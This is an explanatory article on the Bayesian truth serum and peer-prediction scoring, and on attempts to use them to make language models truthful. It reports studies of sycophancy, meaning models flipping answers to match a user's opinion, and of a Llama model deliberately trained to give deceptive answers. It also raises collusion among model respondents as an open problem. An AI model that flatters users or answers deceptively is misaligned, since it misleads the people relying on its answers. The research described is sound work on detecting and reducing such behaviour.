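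Weaver and Prelec (2013) explain in *Creating Truth-Telling Incentives with the Bayesian Truth Serum* that this works because respondents treat their own opinion as evidence about other people's. The expert who predicts 34% knows that those who disagree with her will predict a lower figure, so she expects the average prediction to be too low and her own answer to be surprisingly common.

Liu and Chen's mechanism can elicit a confidence, which the truth serum doesn't do because it never asks the experts how likely the painting is to be genuine. The mechanism uses another respondent's answer as a noisy outcome, estimates the error rates from many questions, and applies the correction above. It assumes that respondents' errors are independent given the truth.

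### Other ways to play the game

Prelec's proof requires that respondents start from the same beliefs and update them correctly, that there are enough respondents that no single answer changes the shares much, and that each expects the others to be honest. Weaver and Prelec doubt that any real survey meets all these conditions.

Even when a survey meets the truth serum's requirements, honesty is only one equilibrium, meaning a pattern in which nobody gains by changing their own report alone. In the idealized case with unlimited respondents, it is also an equilibrium for the experts all to say "fake" whatever they think and predict that everyone will. The actual and predicted shares are then equal, so everyone scores zero. The group's total is no lower than under honesty, because the scores always add up to zero when the two parts have equal weight. The experts could also all say the opposite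 of what they think, which would earn them the same scores as honesty. Liu and Chen cite experiments with peer prediction, the family of mechanisms to which the truth serum belongs, in which people settled on untruthful equilibria more often than on the truthful one.

Weaver and Prelec's own experiments were more encouraging. They showed 133 people 72 names and terms, a third of them invented, and asked which they recognized. Participants who received ordinary instructions claimed to recognize 20% of the invented items, and those paid according to their truth serum scores claimed 14%. When everyone also earned 10 cents for each item they claimed to recognize, the figures were 42% with ordinary instructions and 14% with the truth serum.

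However, the researchers had told the truth-serum group that honesty would score higher. In a later experiment, 27 people saw the resulting payments but received no explanation. They claimed to recognize 19% of the invented items, compared with 13% in an earlier group that had received the explanation and 24% in that earlier experiment's control group. They made fewer false claims as the survey went on, so they did learn from the payments, but the explanation probably accounts for a good part of the effect.

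### One model as its own crowd

Researchers first applied the idea to language models to choose between answers. Goel (2023), in *On the Truthfulness of 'Surprisingly Likely' Responses of Large Language Models*, divided the probability of an answer after the question by its probability after a bare question mark. If the question asks for the seat of the Dutch government, this favors The Hague, because The Hague is an unlikely answer in general. On a test of popular misconceptions, choosing the answer with the highest ratio raised accuracy by up to 24 percentage points for GPT-2 and Llama 2 models. The method only selected among answers already written, so it gave the models no incentive to report truthfully.

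In *Mitigating LLM sycophancy with RL-based fine-tuning*, Mytsyk, Zhang and Krishnamurthy (2026) used the truth serum as a training reward to reduce sycophancy, the tendency to agree with whatever the user seems to believe. They gave SmolLM3-3B, a small open model, true/false questions along with a user's opinion. For each question, the model wrote 64 responses, each containing an answer and a prediction of the percentage of people who would answer "true". They treated the 64 responses as the crowd and rewarded each with its truth-serum score, without using the correct answers.

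On 100 new questions, the share of answers that changed when the prompt included the user's opinion fell from 23% to 4%. Accuracy with the opinion present rose from 80% to 93%. The team also trained the model on parts of the score and on correctness:

| Reward | Change in answer flips | Change in accuracy under pressure |
|---|---|---|
| Full truth-serum score | −19 points | +13 points |
| Score for the answer only | +24 points | −29 points |
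| Score for the prediction only | −14 points | +11 points |
| Correctness | −18 points | +17 points |

The full score reduced flips about as much as correctness did, but it is unclear why. Most of the improvement came from the score for the prediction, which does not depend on the response's own answer and so gives no direct reason to answer honestly. A variant of the truth serum with a stronger guarantee of honesty in small groups increased flips by 11 points. The proof shows that honest answers score higher on average than sycophantic ones in large groups, but not that the training algorithm makes a model honest.

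These results come from one run of each version. Of four other models, only Phi-3 showed a clear drop in flips on these questions, and only under one of two prompts. Ordinary fine-tuning on labelled examples reduced SmolLM3's flips to 1% with about an eightieth of the computation, so the truth serum makes sense mainly where labels are unavailable.

### Respondents who share their mistakes

Using copies of one model satisfies Prelec's assumption of common beliefs, but the copies also share their errors. Mytsyk and colleagues acknowledge that their reward moves the model towards what it already believes, so it would preserve a false belief. If all 64 responses give the same answer and predict that everyone will, they all score zero and the model learns nothing. Correctness-only training pushes models towards such agreement, so heavily trained models may learn little from the method.

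Using different models doesn't fully solve the problem. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) reports that models that got a multiple-choice question wrong picked the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. A majority vote of 15 models was right on 84.3% of questions, while the best single model was right on 90.5%. At least one model was right on 98.4%. The problem may be worse with better models, since *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) finds that errors overlap more among more accurate models. *Consensus is Not Verification* (Denisov-Blanch, Kazdan and colleagues, 2026) tested polling on five benchmarks and found no consistent gain in accuracy, even with 25 times the compute of a single answer.

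Agreement between different models can still help with reasoning problems. *LLMs as a Jury* (2026) found that it was better than one model's sampling agreement at choosing among 12 candidate solutions, raising accuracy from 36.7% to 56.7% on the benchmark where it helped most. The paper attributes this to different models having less overlap in their errors. Agreement between models can't help where they have all learned the same misconception.

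Peer prediction can also reward a model for how informative its answer is about other models' answers. Qiu, Carroll and Allen (2026), in *Truthfulness Despite Weak Supervision*, had a small "expert" model estimate the probability of one model's answer before and after reading another's. The other model's score is

log P(first answer | other answer) − log P(first answer)

If reading the other answer raises the probability from 30% to 60%, the score is log 2, or 0.69. The researchers first trained Llama 3.1 8B to give deceptive answers, then trained it to prefer high-scoring ones. The second round of training restored most of the lost accuracy, even though the expert had only 135 million parameters. Asking a judge with 7 billion parameters to rate the answers directly worked less well.

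In that experiment, four copies of Llama supplied the candidate answers, and only one was instructed to deceive. The other three formed a majority that honest answers could agree with. Qiu and colleagues leave open what happens when respondents collude.

Chen, Zhu and colleagues (2025), in *Incentivizing Truthful Language Models via Peer Elicitation Games*, designed a score that gives nothing for uninformative agreement. Several models judge whether answers are right. For each pair of judges, the program counts their four combinations of verdicts in two separate batches of answers. It then calculates

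(both say right × both say wrong) − (only the first says right × only the second says right)

for each batch and multiplies the two results. Suppose that in each batch of 20 answers, both judges say right 8 times, both say wrong 8 times, and they disagree twice in each direction. Each batch gives 64 − 4 = 60, and the payment is 3,600. A judge who always says "right" earns zero, because two of the four counts are then zero and both products vanish.

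Chen and colleagues report that the method improved factual accuracy by over 10% compared with existing methods. But if the two judges share every misconception, never disagree, and split their verdicts evenly, each batch gives 100 and the payment rises to 10,000. The program uses only the verdicts, so the payment is the same whether the judges agree because they know the answer or because they make the same mistake. Someone has to check at least a sample of the answers against the facts to find out which it is.
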